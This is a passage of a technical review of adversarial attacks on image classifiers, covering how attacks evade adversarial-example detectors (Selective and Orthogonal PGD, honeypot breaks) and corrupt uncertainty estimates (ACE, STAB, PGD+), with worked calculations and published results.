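The single step can also move each pixel in only one direction, even when the classification and variance terms favor opposite ones. For example, if the gradient at one pixel is 0.3 for the classification term and −0.5 for the variance term, the sum is 0.25 with μ = 0.1, and the pixel moves in the direction that lowers the probability of the true class. With μ = 1 the sum is −0.2, and the pixel moves the opposite way. Such conflicts are likely because the attack starts from an image that the network labels correctly. The random versions of the network mostly predict the right label there, so the easiest way to reduce their variance is usually to raise the probability they assign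 to it. Researchers showed in 2020 and 2021 that attacks with many steps can run into a similar conflict.

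## 2020 to 2021, how a weighted sum can waste the perturbation budget

The weighted-sum attack of Sheikholeslami's group took a single step, which may explain why it failed. Work in 2020 and 2021 showed that a weighted sum can also misdirect an attack that takes many steps. The same work introduced attacks that need no weight because they choose a single objective to pursue at each step.

### Two conditions at once

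Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, trace the difficulty to the way attackers pose the problem. Early attacks looked for the smallest change that gives an image a target label t:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the classifier giving x + δ the label t

Gradient descent cannot search this way directly. The images that a network labels t form an irregular set, and no formula returns the nearest point in it. Carlini and Wagner's basic attack therefore moved the condition into the objective, with a constant c to weight it. PGD exchanges the two parts instead:

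minimise L(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the cross-entropy loss for the target class. The budget is the only remaining constraint, and the projection enforces it at every step.

A detector adds another condition. Let g(x) be the detector's score minus its threshold, so that the detector accepts x when g(x) ≤ 0. For a threshold on uncertainty, g(x) = u(x) − τ. The attacker can make either the label or the detector score the objective, but the other remains a constraint. Both are non-linear functions of the pixels, so swapping the objective and the constraint, which worked for PGD, still leaves a non-linear constraint.

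The usual answer was to put both into the objective:

minimise L(x′, t) + λ g(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The weight λ sets how much a change in the detector score counts against a change in the classification loss. With λ = 2, a fall of 0.1 in the detector score offsets a rise of 0.2 in the classification loss. This tradeoff is of little use to an attacker, because the attack must meet both conditions and gains nothing from meeting one by a wide margin.

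### Perturbation waste

Bryniarski and colleagues call the result of a bad trade perturbation waste. Suppose that an attack succeeds when c₁(x′) ≤ 0 and c₂(x′) ≤ 0. The image x′ has perturbation waste if, for some margin m,

c₁(x′) < −m < 0 and c₂(x′) > 0,

or the same with the two conditions exchanged. The attack has gone further than necessary on one condition and has not met the other.

Even a perfect optimiser can end up with such an image. In the following example, there are two classes, the budget allows three altered images, and the detector's score does not depend on the class probabilities.

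| Image | Probability of target class | L | g | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 1.7 | Sum, λ = 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.51 | −0.05 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.26 | Wrong label, accepted |
| B | 0.999 | 0.00 | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.50 | Wrong label, flagged |
| C | 0.3 | 1.20 | −0.40 | 0.80 | 0.52 | −0.80 | Right label, accepted |

Only image A is a successful attack. With λ = 1, the sum is lowest for B, which the network mislabels with more confidence than the attack needs, but which the detector flags. With λ = 5, it is lowest for C, whose detector score is far below the threshold but whose label has not changed. A has the lowest sum only when λ is between about 1.46 and 1.98. The attacker does not know this range beforehand, and it differs from image to image.

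The budget limits the distance from the original image and not the length of the path, so later steps can reverse a wasted change. This helps only if reversing the change improves the attack's loss.

### One weight for the whole search

The weight must both rank the final images correctly and guide the search to them. Bryniarski's group note that the best weight may change between the start and end of a run, and that in the worst case no single value works throughout. Carlini and Wagner had already encountered a severe case of this problem with dropout variance, whose gradient nearly vanished for confident predictions.

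*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) includes measurements that show how the conflict can develop. Its detector estimates a network's intermediate activations from its last ones and treats large errors as suspicious. The paper compares the direction in pixel space that raises the classification loss fastest with the one that lowers the detector's reconstruction score fastest. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 when they agree, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The median cosine was −0.031 on 1,000 clean images and −0.762 on 1,000 images that PGD had already caused the network to mislabel. The cosine was negative for 99.8% of the mislabelled images.

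A short calculation shows what this could mean for λ. Let the classification gradient have length a and the detector gradient length 1, and let the cosine be −k. A small step along the weighted sum improves both objectives only if

a·k < λ < a/k.

The length a also changes during the attack. If it follows 1 − p, the rate at which the loss changes with the true class's logit, it grows from 0.01 to 0.99 as p, the probability of the true class, falls from 0.99 to 0.01. With Yun's medians for k, λ must then lie between 0.0003 and 0.32 at the start and between 0.75 and 1.30 at the end, so no fixed λ satisfies both conditions.

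A search can still succeed if some of its steps make one objective worse, so the calculation does not prove that a fixed weight fails. The conflict also depends on the detector. The second part of Yun's detector measures how much the output changes under learned transformations of the image. On the mislabelled images, the median cosine between this part's direction and the classification direction was 0.088.

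A typical clean image already has an uncertainty below the uncertainty detector's threshold, so it satisfies the detector condition before the attack begins. The weighted sum still rewards lowering the uncertainty further, which tends to favour the true class, as in the single-step attack of Sheikholeslami's group.

### Switching from the classifier to the detector

Attackers had already tried to avoid the weight by attacking the classifier first. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The designers of nearly all these defences had already presented adaptive attacks against them. One defence paired an ordinary classifier with a separate detector for each class and accepted a label only if the detector for that class gave the image a high enough score.

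The designers' attack raised the classification loss until the label was wrong, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. The highest-scoring detector might not belong to the predicted class, and raising its score then did not help get the label accepted. Tramèr's group described this as a waste of the perturbation budget.

Their replacement fixed a target class t and used one of two objectives, depending on the current image:

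- While the logit of t leads every other logit by less than κ, increase its lead.
- Once the lead reaches κ, increase the score of the detector for t.

The small margin κ keeps the next step from reversing the wrong label. The group ran 100 PGD steps for each wrong class and kept the best result. At a false positive rate of 5%, this lowered the system's robust accuracy, the share of images on which the attack fails, from 30% to 11%. The better objective may not account for the whole improvement, because the new attack also tried every wrong class.

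In another case the group found a single objective that served both purposes. The detector added random noise to an image and checked whether the logits shifted unusually. Ordinary PGD gave itself away by making the network too confident, while the Carlini and Wagner attack stopped so close to the decision boundary that noise often changed the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised

‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖²,

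where Z gives the logits and xₜ is an ordinary image from another class. An exact match changes the label and gives the altered image the same confidence as the ordinary one. The detector, which its designers had credited with catching 71.4% of attacks, caught 17% of these images when it used one source of noise. It caught none after the group averaged the objective over the noise as well. This resembles Malinin and Gales's attack with swapped probabilities, and like that attack it demands more than evasion strictly requires.

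### The honeypot detector

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) tried to trap attackers. They blended faint patterns of small squares into some training images, with a different pattern for each label, and taught the network to give any image containing a pattern the matching label. The patterns create shortcuts between classes that gradient-based attacks tend to follow.

The defender averages the activations that a pattern produces just before the softmax layer to get the pattern's signature φ. The detector flags a new image x if the cosine similarity between its activations h(x) and the signature is too high. On CIFAR-10, with a pattern for every label and a false positive rate of 5%, it detected between 94% and 100% of the examples from six standard attacks.

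Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, began with a weighted sum:

maximise L(x + δ, y) − λ · sim(h(x + δ), φ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ 8/255 in the L-infinity norm

Here L is the cross-entropy loss for the true class y, and sim is the cosine similarity. A manual search found that λ = 5 was too small and λ = 10 too large. With λ = 8 and 100 steps, the attack lowered the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than random guessing. The defence's designers had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. They had also tried a weighted sum of the same form, which failed for reasons Carlini could not explain.

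The second attack did not use a weighted sum. At each step, Carlini checked whether the classifier still labeled the image correctly. If it did, the step raised the classification loss, after removing the part of the gradient that would have changed the similarity to the signature. If it didn't, the step lowered that similarity. This attack lowered the detector's AUC to 0.02. With the threshold set to flag 10% of clean images, the detector caught none of the adversarial ones.

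The comparison is useful because both attacks faced the same detector with the same budget, and λ was tuned for the weighted sum. At an AUC of 0.46, some attacks still score above any reasonable detection threshold, whereas at 0.02 nearly every adversarial image looks less suspicious than a clean one. But Carlini changed two things at once and gave no result for alternation with ordinary gradient steps, so the gain could have come from either change or from both.

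An attacker who did not know the signature could estimate it well enough by averaging the activations of their own adversarial examples, because the trap makes those examples resemble the signature.

Shan's group responded by comparing only a random subset of neurons, which the defender could change at any time. Carlini then helped them test the revised detector on MNIST, using attacks that ran for 10,000 steps and jointly optimised misclassification and distance from the signature. An attacker with full knowledge of the signature succeeded almost 90% of the time against the original detector and about 40% of the time when the detector sampled 5% of the neurons. Shan and colleagues regarded the improvement as preliminary.

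### Removing the conflicting part of a step

Alternation can make slow progress because a step on one objective may undo the previous step on the other. Carlini's remedy was an orthogonal projection. Let a be the gradient of the classification loss that the attacker wants to raise, and b the gradient of the detector score that should stay low. The step

s = a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b

is what remains of a after removing its component along b.

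Take an image with two pixels, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6). Both gradients have length 1, and a·b = 0.8. A step along a would raise the loss by 1 per unit of step size but would also raise the detector score by 0.8. The projection gives

s = (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48).

Since s·b = 0.36 × 0.8 − 0.48 × 0.6 = 0, this step leaves the detector score unchanged to first order. The loss still rises, but at a rate of 0.36.

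The formula printed in Carlini's note divides by ‖a‖‖b‖ instead of ‖b‖². The two are equal when the gradients have the same length, as they do here. When the lengths differ, the printed step is generally not orthogonal to b. For example, it would not be orthogonal here if the detector gradient were twice or half as long.

| Detector gradient b | Correct step | Printed step | Change in loss, printed step | Change in score, printed step |
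|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.36, −0.48) | (0.36, −0.48) | +0.36 | 0 |
| (1.6, 1.2) | (0.36, −0.48) | (−0.28, −0.96) | −0.28 | −1.6 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | (0.36, −0.48) | (0.68, −0.24) | +0.68 | +0.2 |

In the second row, a step meant to cause misclassification makes the correct label more secure. In the third, the step makes the image easier to detect. The correct step is the same in every row because rescaling b does not change its direction.

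Two standard steps in PGD can also break the orthogonality. Taking the sign of (0.36, −0.48) gives (1, −1), which raises the score in the first row by 0.2. Clipping a pixel at the edge of the budget also changes the update's direction. The update rules from Carlini and from Bryniarski's group both omit the sign function, but both attacks still have to keep the image within the budget.

The projection discards useful progress when the objectives agree. If b = (−0.8, 0.6), a plain step along a would both raise the loss and lower the detector score. The orthogonal step, (0.36, 0.48), does not lower the score and raises the loss by almost two thirds less.

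### Selective PGD and Orthogonal PGD

Bryniarski's group turned the idea into two general attacks. Selective PGD, in its targeted form, repeats these steps:

1. Find the classifier's label for the current image.
2. If the label is not t, take a gradient step that lowers L(x′, t).
3. If the label is t, take a gradient step that lowers g(x′).
4. Project the image back into the budget around the original x.

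Orthogonal PGD follows the same rule but changes the direction of each step. With a now standing for the gradient of L(x′, t) and b for the gradient of g, it moves against

a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b if the label is not t, and

b − (a·b / ‖a‖²) a if the label is t.

Carlini had projected only the classification steps. Orthogonal PGD also projects the steps that lower the detector score, to limit their effect on the classification loss. The projection subscripts in the paper's formula are reversed. In the usual notation, the formula would only rescale each gradient, but the accompanying text makes clear that each step should be orthogonal to the other objective's gradient.

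Neither attack has a λ to tune. A difference in scale between the two losses also doesn't affect which objective Selective PGD chooses, although the size of a plain gradient step still depends on the length of the gradient. Selective PGD never lowers the detector score while the label is not one the attacker wants, so it avoids the waste seen in image C above. Orthogonal PGD uses the same switching rule.

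### Four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues defined the attack success rate at N, or SR@N, to measure both conditions together. The defender sets the threshold so that the detector flags N% of clean images. SR@N is then the share of targeted attacks that produce the target label and escape detection. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that every image received the target label and the detector caught 6% of them, or that 94% received the target label and the detector caught none.

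SR@50 is harder for the attacker because the defender is willing to reject half of all clean images. The group chose each target at random from the wrong classes, which is also harder for the attacker than accepting any wrong label.

They tested the honeypot detector and three others:

- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise adversarial inputs from the activations in the classifier's dense layers.
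- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that sees a transformed version of the image, and looks for differences between their predictions.
- SPAM uses statistics about neighbouring pixels, a technique from the search for messages hidden in images. Its features are not differentiable, so the group used a smooth approximation to obtain gradients. They also replaced the original final classifier with a small neural network.

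The SPAM test used ImageNet and the others used CIFAR-10. All budgets are in the L-infinity norm.

| Detector | Attack | SR@5, ε = 0.01 | SR@50, ε = 0.01 | SR@5, ε = 0.031 | SR@50, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Orthogonal | 1.0 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Honeypot | Selective | 0.998 | 0.505 | 0.996 | 0.628 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Orthogonal | 0.374 | 0.163 | 1.0 | 0.718 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Selective | 0.83 | 0.441 | 1.0 | 0.865 |
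| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Orthogonal | 0.931 | 0.766 | 1.0 | 0.984 |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Selective | 0.911 | 0.491 | 1.0 | 0.886 |
| SPAM | Orthogonal | 0.988 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 0.62 |

At the larger budget, every attack had an SR@5 of at least 99.6%. In the defences' original evaluations, as Bryniarski's group reported them for ε = 0.01, the attacker's success rate was 2% against the honeypot, at most 13% against Dense Layer Analysis, at most 9% against the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector and 3% against SPAM.

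Orthogonal PGD did much better than selective PGD against the honeypot at a 50% false positive rate, but it did worse against Dense Layer Analysis. There, at ε = 0.01, the selective attack had an SR@5 of 0.83, compared with 0.374 for the orthogonal one. The projection may have discarded helpful parts of the gradient in that case, but the success rates alone are not enough to confirm this. An attacker who wants a reliable test should run both attacks.

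The results show that the original evaluations were too weak. It is less clear why, because the tables compare the new attacks with those evaluations and include no carefully tuned weighted sum. Yun's group later found a case in which the older weighted-sum design did better than Orthogonal PGD. With a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, their system's robust accuracy was 33.7% under Orthogonal PGD and 20.7% under a weighted sum with the best of three weights. A weighted sum therefore risks wasting perturbation, but it is not always the weaker attack.

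In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) found almost no difference between the two newer attacks. They trained detectors with six network designs and attacked them with a budget of 16/255. On CIFAR-10, the average SR@5 was 84% for Orthogonal PGD and 85% for Selective PGD. On SVHN and part of ImageNet, both averages were at least 98%. Further training the detectors on examples from Orthogonal PGD reduced both averages to 2% or less.

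Those results suggest that the attacks missed some adversarial examples. Success against the retrained detectors generally fell as the budget grew, and some smaller budgets gave an SR@5 as high as 17%. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so an ideal attack could never do worse with it.

### Alternating and fixed schedules

Selective and Orthogonal PGD use the current label to choose whether each step attacks the classifier or the detector. If a step against the detector restores the correct label, the next step attacks the classifier again. In a fixed two-stage schedule, such as the one PGD+ uses, every step in the second stage lowers the uncertainty, even if the correct label has returned. The attack may then only make the network more certain of the right answer.

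*New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes a schedule between the two, in which odd-numbered steps attack the classifier and even-numbered steps attack the detector, for 20 steps in all. The attack can restore the wrong label if the image returns to its correct one, but it uses half its steps on the classifier even when the label has been wrong for some time.

The ability to return matters more for some detectors than for others. The honeypot's similarity score has no direct connection to the label, so lowering it can easily move an image back across the decision boundary. Entropy, by contrast, is highest in a single network with two classes when both have a probability of 0.5. If the true class has fallen to 0.45, a small enough step that lowers entropy must also lower that probability, so the second stage reinforces the error.

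This guarantee does not hold with more classes, because the pixel changes that lower entropy fastest may raise the true class's score more than that of the leading wrong class. Large steps can also cross the decision boundary. A fixed schedule is safest when its first stage ends well inside the wrong class's region, where a small move back toward the boundary does not restore the correct label.

Against uncertainty detectors, switching objectives as soon as the label changes starts the second stage at the decision boundary, where entropy tends to be high and the attack may cross back and forth. Tramèr's margin κ reduces this problem by requiring the new label to have a clear lead before the switch. Further classification steps can also help with the second objective. BIM-B, for example, lowered dropout variance by continuing past the boundary, although it was not designed to. Such steps may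 therefore be useful against an uncertainty threshold, even though they would be wasted against a honeypot.

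## 2021 to 2025, attacks on the uncertainty estimate alone

An attacker may want to corrupt an uncertainty estimate without caring whether the label is right. If a doctor gives extra time only to the scans that a system marks as uncertain, an attacker can create needless work by raising the uncertainty of every scan, or hide the scans that need a second look by lowering it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack that raises uncertainty an under-confidence attack and one that lowers it an over-confidence attack. The second stage of a two-stage attack uses the objective of the over-confidence attack.

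### Making errors look more certain than correct answers

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) introduced the Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. ACE lowers a classifier's confidence in its correct predictions and raises its confidence in its wrong ones, without changing any predicted labels. Accuracy stays the same, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not detect the attack.

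ACE needs the true label y and a confidence score κ, usually the softmax probability of the predicted class. It treats each image x as follows:

1. Compute η, the sign of the gradient of κ with respect to the pixels.
2. If the predicted label is y, set x′ = x − εη. Otherwise, set x′ = x + εη.
3. If x′ has the same predicted label as x, stop. If not, halve ε and repeat step 2.
4. After 15 failed attempts, leave the image unchanged.

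Suppose a classifier labels three images correctly, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and a fourth wrongly, with a confidence of 0.60. A threshold of 0.75 accepts only the three correct labels. If ACE changes the confidences to 0.60, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.85, the same threshold accepts only the wrong label. The labels don't change, so accuracy over all four images stays at 75%.

Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage by averaging the error rate on accepted inputs over all acceptance rates. This average, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is close to 1 minus the average selective accuracy that Feng's group used. The following results are for EfficientNetB0, an image classifier, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The attacker had full access to the network, and pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

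| ε | Average ε after halving | AURC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.069 | 77.67% |
| 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.081 | 77.67% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.292 | 77.67% |
| 0.005 | 0.0026 | 0.553 | 77.67% |

At ε = 0.005, almost all of the network's 20% most confident predictions were wrong, so the attack could do little more damage. The network mislabels a share r = 22.33% of the images. If it were more confident in every error than in every correct prediction, the AURC would reach its maximum of r(1 + ln(1/r)), or 0.558.

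The budgets in the table are far below the 0.031 commonly used for CIFAR-10. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so rounding the pixels to whole levels would erase it. The largest budget is about 1.3 levels.

ACE also worked against an ensemble of five networks, raising its AURC from 0.064 to 0.523 at ε = 0.005. An attacker who could see only the predicted labels of EfficientNetB0 and computed gradients on ten substitute networks raised EfficientNetB0's AURC to 0.301 at ε = 0.05.

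Attacking a different quantity from the one a system used for rejection sometimes did more damage. SelectiveNet has a separate output that decides whether to reject an input. In one version trained on CIFAR-10, the error rate on accepted images rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when Galil and El-Yaniv attacked that output, and to 8.29% when they attacked the softmax probability instead. In three of four tests with Monte Carlo dropout and ε = 0.005, attacking the softmax probability of a single pass without dropout did more damage than attacking the entropy of the dropout passes.

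ACE is hard to use on a large scale because it needs true labels, although an attacker could get approximate labels from another accurate model. ACE also depends on errors that the classifier already makes. In the same study, a ResNet18 network mislabelled 5.02% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The attack could make those errors look certain, but it could not cause new ones at any perturbation budget.

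### Lowering uncertainty without the true label

Ledda and colleagues dropped the true label and lowered uncertainty on every input. They defined the over-confidence attack as minimising an uncertainty measure U(x + δ) within the budget, and the under-confidence attack as maximising it, but implemented only the former. In a study of whether adversarial training also protects uncertainty estimates, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, gave a practical loss for each direction:

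- over-confidence: minimise −log p(ŷ | x + δ)
- under-confidence: minimise −(1/K) Σ log p(k | x + δ), summed over the K classes

Here ŷ is the predicted class. The over-confidence loss is lowest when the classifier assigns all the probability to ŷ, and the under-confidence loss is lowest when it assigns every class the same probability.

The 2023 experiments compared three objectives for models that average over several predictions.

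| Attack | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| Minimum variance attack (MVA) | The variance of the individual predictions |
| Auto-target attack (ATA) | −log p̄(c), where c is the most likely wrong class |
| Stabilising attack (STAB) | −log p̄(ŷ), where ŷ is the predicted class |

Ledda's group ran the attacks on CIFAR-10 for 150 PGD steps, with L-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. On the dropout networks, STAB lowered both entropy and variance more than the other two attacks, even though one of them, MVA, targets variance directly. Similarly, the softmax attack had often outperformed the direct attack on dropout entropy.

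With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attacks reduced the variance to around 10⁻⁶ in ensembles of five networks and 10⁻⁴ in networks trained with dropout. Ledda's group concluded that ensembles were the least robust method they tested, but Galil and El-Yaniv had found ensembles more resilient than a single network. The two studies made different comparisons, and absolute variance is a poor basis for ranking the methods. If clean images mostly have a variance well above 10⁻⁴, a threshold chosen for clean images would accept the attacked images in both cases.

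The group also attacked semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a photograph. With a budget of 2/255, MVA lowered the variance overall but left the edges of objects uncertain, probably because the label has to change abruptly there. A second attack pushed every pixel towards the class that most pixels already had, usually the background:

minimise −Σ log p(c at pixel ω), summed over all pixels ω

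In the two photographs that the paper shows, the background attack lowered the uncertainty across the whole image. Pushing the pixels towards wrong labels in the same way lowered it less. The background attack can still cause errors, because it makes the model confidently label an object's pixels as background.

### Uncertainty can rise before it falls

ATA has to change the predicted label. Ledda and colleagues found that uncertainty first grew as the prediction moved from the correct class to the wrong one, then fell as the wrong class's score rose further above the correct class's.

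The result therefore depends on which image the attack keeps from its run. If it keeps an image because the network mislabels it, a small budget leaves the uncertainty higher than before the attack. If it keeps the image with the lowest uncertainty, the uncertainty falls steadily as the budget grows, but the network may still label the image correctly. To evade a detector, an attacker would need to choose the least uncertain image among those the network mislabels.

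In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern as they increased the attack budget. They tested four kinds of network that return a Dirichlet distribution, including a later version of the Prior Network. They used PGD with an L2 budget to attack the classification loss alone. Their detector used differential entropy, which is low when the Dirichlet distribution is concentrated around one set of class probabilities.

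The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for telling altered CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. With equal numbers of each, random guessing scores about 50%, and the lowest possible score is about 31%.

| L2 budget | PostNet | PriorNet | DDNet | EvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63.4% | 53.3% | 55.8% | 48.4% |
| 0.2 | 66.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| 0.5 | 42.1% | 55.6% | 57.3% | 46.3% |
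| 1.0 | 32.9% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 46.3% |
| 4.0 | 31.2% | 35.4% | 31.4% | 42.5% |

As the attack budget grew, detection improved at first for three of the four networks, then became worse than guessing. At an L2 budget of 1.0, PostNet already assigned nearly every altered image higher certainty than the clean images. This budget is smaller than the L2 distance of 1.74 that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows.

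### Inputs that belong to no class

An out-of-distribution input, such as a letter given to a digit classifier, has no correct label. Any label the system accepts is an error, so lowering the uncertainty is enough for the attack to succeed.

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, pushed out-of-domain inputs towards whichever class the model already favoured, using the same kind of loss as STAB. They tested several methods, including DUE and SNGP, which both combine a neural network with a Gaussian process. The systems rejected any prediction with confidence below 0.9.

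For models trained on MNIST digits, the out-of-distribution inputs were letters from notMNIST. Ten attack steps with a perturbation budget of 0.1 cut DUE's rejection rate from 69% to 1%. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the inputs were SVHN house numbers, and the budget was 0.016. SNGP's rejection rate fell from 90% to 2%, but DUE's fell only from 95% to 81%.

A single-step attack on deep ensembles appeared to work less well when the changes were larger. On the house numbers, the rejection rate was 53% without an attack, 59% at a budget of 0.031 and 76% at 0.063. Zeng and colleagues, who ran the attack, proposed that each dataset has its own best budget. But the rise suggests that the single step was too long, and is not evidence that the ensembles were robust.

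Kopetzki and colleagues directly lowered the differential entropy of SVHN images. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the score for separating them from CIFAR-10 images fell from 82% to 23% for PostNet and from 83% to 21% for DDNet. Raising the differential entropy of the CIFAR-10 images instead had a similar effect.

Ledda's group mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned. As the budget for altering the CIFAR-100 images grew, the systems began to reject the CIFAR-10 images before the CIFAR-100 ones. The group also tested DUQ, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class centre. Its accuracy on accepted images did not fall to zero at large budgets, and the group suggested that the altered images could not get close enough to a centre. Another possible explanation is that the attack could not use the larger budgets, because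 its ten steps of 0.001 could move a pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255.

### Choosing the whole predictive distribution

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker choose what the model should predict, in regression as well as classification. Their point attack moves the expected value of some function g of the outcome towards a target G*:

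minimise ‖ E[g(x′, y)] − G* ‖²

If g turns each label into a vector with a 1 for that class and 0 elsewhere, the expected value is the averaged prediction p̄. Setting every entry of G* to 1/K then raises the entropy. The distribution attack instead starts from a complete target distribution π_A:

minimise KL( π_A ‖ p(y | x′, D) )

For a classifier, this becomes the STAB loss when the target assigns all probability to ŷ, and the under-confidence loss, up to a constant, when the target is uniform.

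The gradient of the distribution attack contains a ratio of two averages over the weights. For a single class it is

−E[∇p(y | x′, ω)] / E[p(y | x′, ω)].

Estimating both averages from a few weight samples gives a biased ratio. With one sample, the estimate is the gradient of that sample's loss, so the attack follows the average of the individual losses instead of the loss of the averaged prediction. Arce and colleagues removed the bias with a series of corrections, each accounting for a doubling of the number of samples. They computed a random selection of the corrections and divided each by its probability of selection, which makes the estimate correct on average. For example, a correction computed a quarter of the time is multiplied by four.

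They tested both attacks on a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of ten units each. They trained it on MNIST with variational inference and used notMNIST letters as out-of-distribution inputs. Without an attack, the digits mostly had low entropy and the letters had higher entropy.

An attack with an L2 budget of 0.5, or about 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly, raised the entropy of the digits so much that entropy became nearly useless for telling letters from digits. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but the same budget still almost removed the difference between the two groups. The researchers also simulated a system that kept only the least uncertain images from an equal mixture of digits and letters. Under attack, its accuracy fell sharply no matter how many images it kept.

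The experiment used different data to compare raising and lowering entropy. It raised the entropy of digits, which started near zero, far below the maximum of 2.30, and lowered the entropy of letters, which started at intermediate values. It did not lower the entropy of digits that an attack had already caused the network to mislabel, so it does not show how hard the second stage of a two-stage attack would be.

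The distribution attack raised entropy more than the point attack did on digits, but the two performed similarly on letters. Vanishing gradients may explain the difference. If the top class has a probability of 0.9999, the gradient of the point attack's squared distance with respect to that class's logit has a magnitude of about 0.0002, compared with about 0.9 for the distribution attack's loss. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout variance had failed because of a similar problem.

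### Starting from a correct label

When an over-confidence attack on a detector of adversarial examples starts from a clean image, it usually just reinforces the correct label. If the predicted class ŷ is the true class y, STAB and PGD have exactly opposite objectives, because STAB lowers the classification loss −log p̄(ŷ) and PGD raises it. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.80. STAB might raise this to 0.99, which lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.06. The detector would accept the image, but the label would still be correct. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ledda and colleagues, neither STAB nor MVA reduced accuracy.

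If the attack starts from an image that the network already mislabels, the same loss makes the network more confident in the wrong label. ACE does this with a network's natural errors, and its results suggest that a very small perturbation budget can be enough to raise that confidence. But ACE also lowered the network's confidence in its correct predictions, which made it easier to rank the errors above them. An attacker who alters only the adversarial images would not have that advantage. With a natural error, the attacker can also use the whole budget to lower uncertainty, while an attacker who must first cause the error has to do both within the same distance of the original image.

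## 2024, the PGD+ attack step by step

The PGD+ attack makes a network mislabel an image and then lowers the uncertainty of the wrong prediction, all within one perturbation budget. Feng and colleagues published it in 2024 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They designed it to attack Bayesian neural networks with a detector that rejects inputs whose total uncertainty is too high. Both stages use ordinary PGD and differ only in their objective.

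### The two stages

The attack uses ŷ, the label that the BNN gives the clean image x, in place of the true label. Each prediction p̄ averages ten weight samples. PGD+ has two stages:

1. For 40 steps, raise the classification loss: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇[−log p̄(ŷ | xₜ)]) )
2. From the resulting image, lower the total uncertainty for another 40 steps: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇H(p̄(xₜ))) )

With ten weight samples at each of 80 steps, the attack runs the network forwards and backwards 800 times per image. The L-infinity budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

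In both stages, the projection Π returns the image to the allowed region around the original x, so the two stages share one radius. If a pixel has an original value of 120 and the budget is 8, the first stage may raise it to 128, and the second can then move it anywhere between 112 and 128. If an implementation centred the second projection on the result of the first stage, the pixel could reach 136, a total change of 16, and a comparison with PGD at a budget of 8 would be unfair.

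The second stage has enough steps to undo the first stage's changes. When Feng's group re-ran another team's attack, they set the step size to a tenth of the perturbation budget. At that size, a pixel needs 20 steps to cross its allowed range, and the second stage has 40.

Unlike ACE, PGD+ does not need the true label, because it lowers uncertainty on every image. Using ŷ in the first stage also avoids label leakage, in which an attack that uses the true label gives the network information about that label through the altered image.

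The first stage moves the image away from the predicted label. If the network already mislabels the clean image, this may restore the right label, and the second stage then makes the network more certain of it. If a network labels 95% of clean images correctly and the attack changes every predicted label, the accuracy afterwards could still be as high as 5%. An attacker who knew the true labels could skip the first stage for images the network already mislabels.

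Unlike Orthogonal PGD, PGD+ switches objectives after step 40 whether or not the label has changed. On an undefended network, 40 steps are usually more than enough to change it. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended ImageNet network with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, and the label changed after a median of three steps. If a BNN's label changes as quickly, most of the first stage takes place after the change and moves the image further from the decision boundary.

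Some images take much longer to misclassify, especially when the network has a defence. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD can need thousands of steps for them. If the network still classifies an image correctly at step 40, PGD+ uses the remaining 40 steps to attack the uncertainty estimate, while plain PGD would continue to attack the label.

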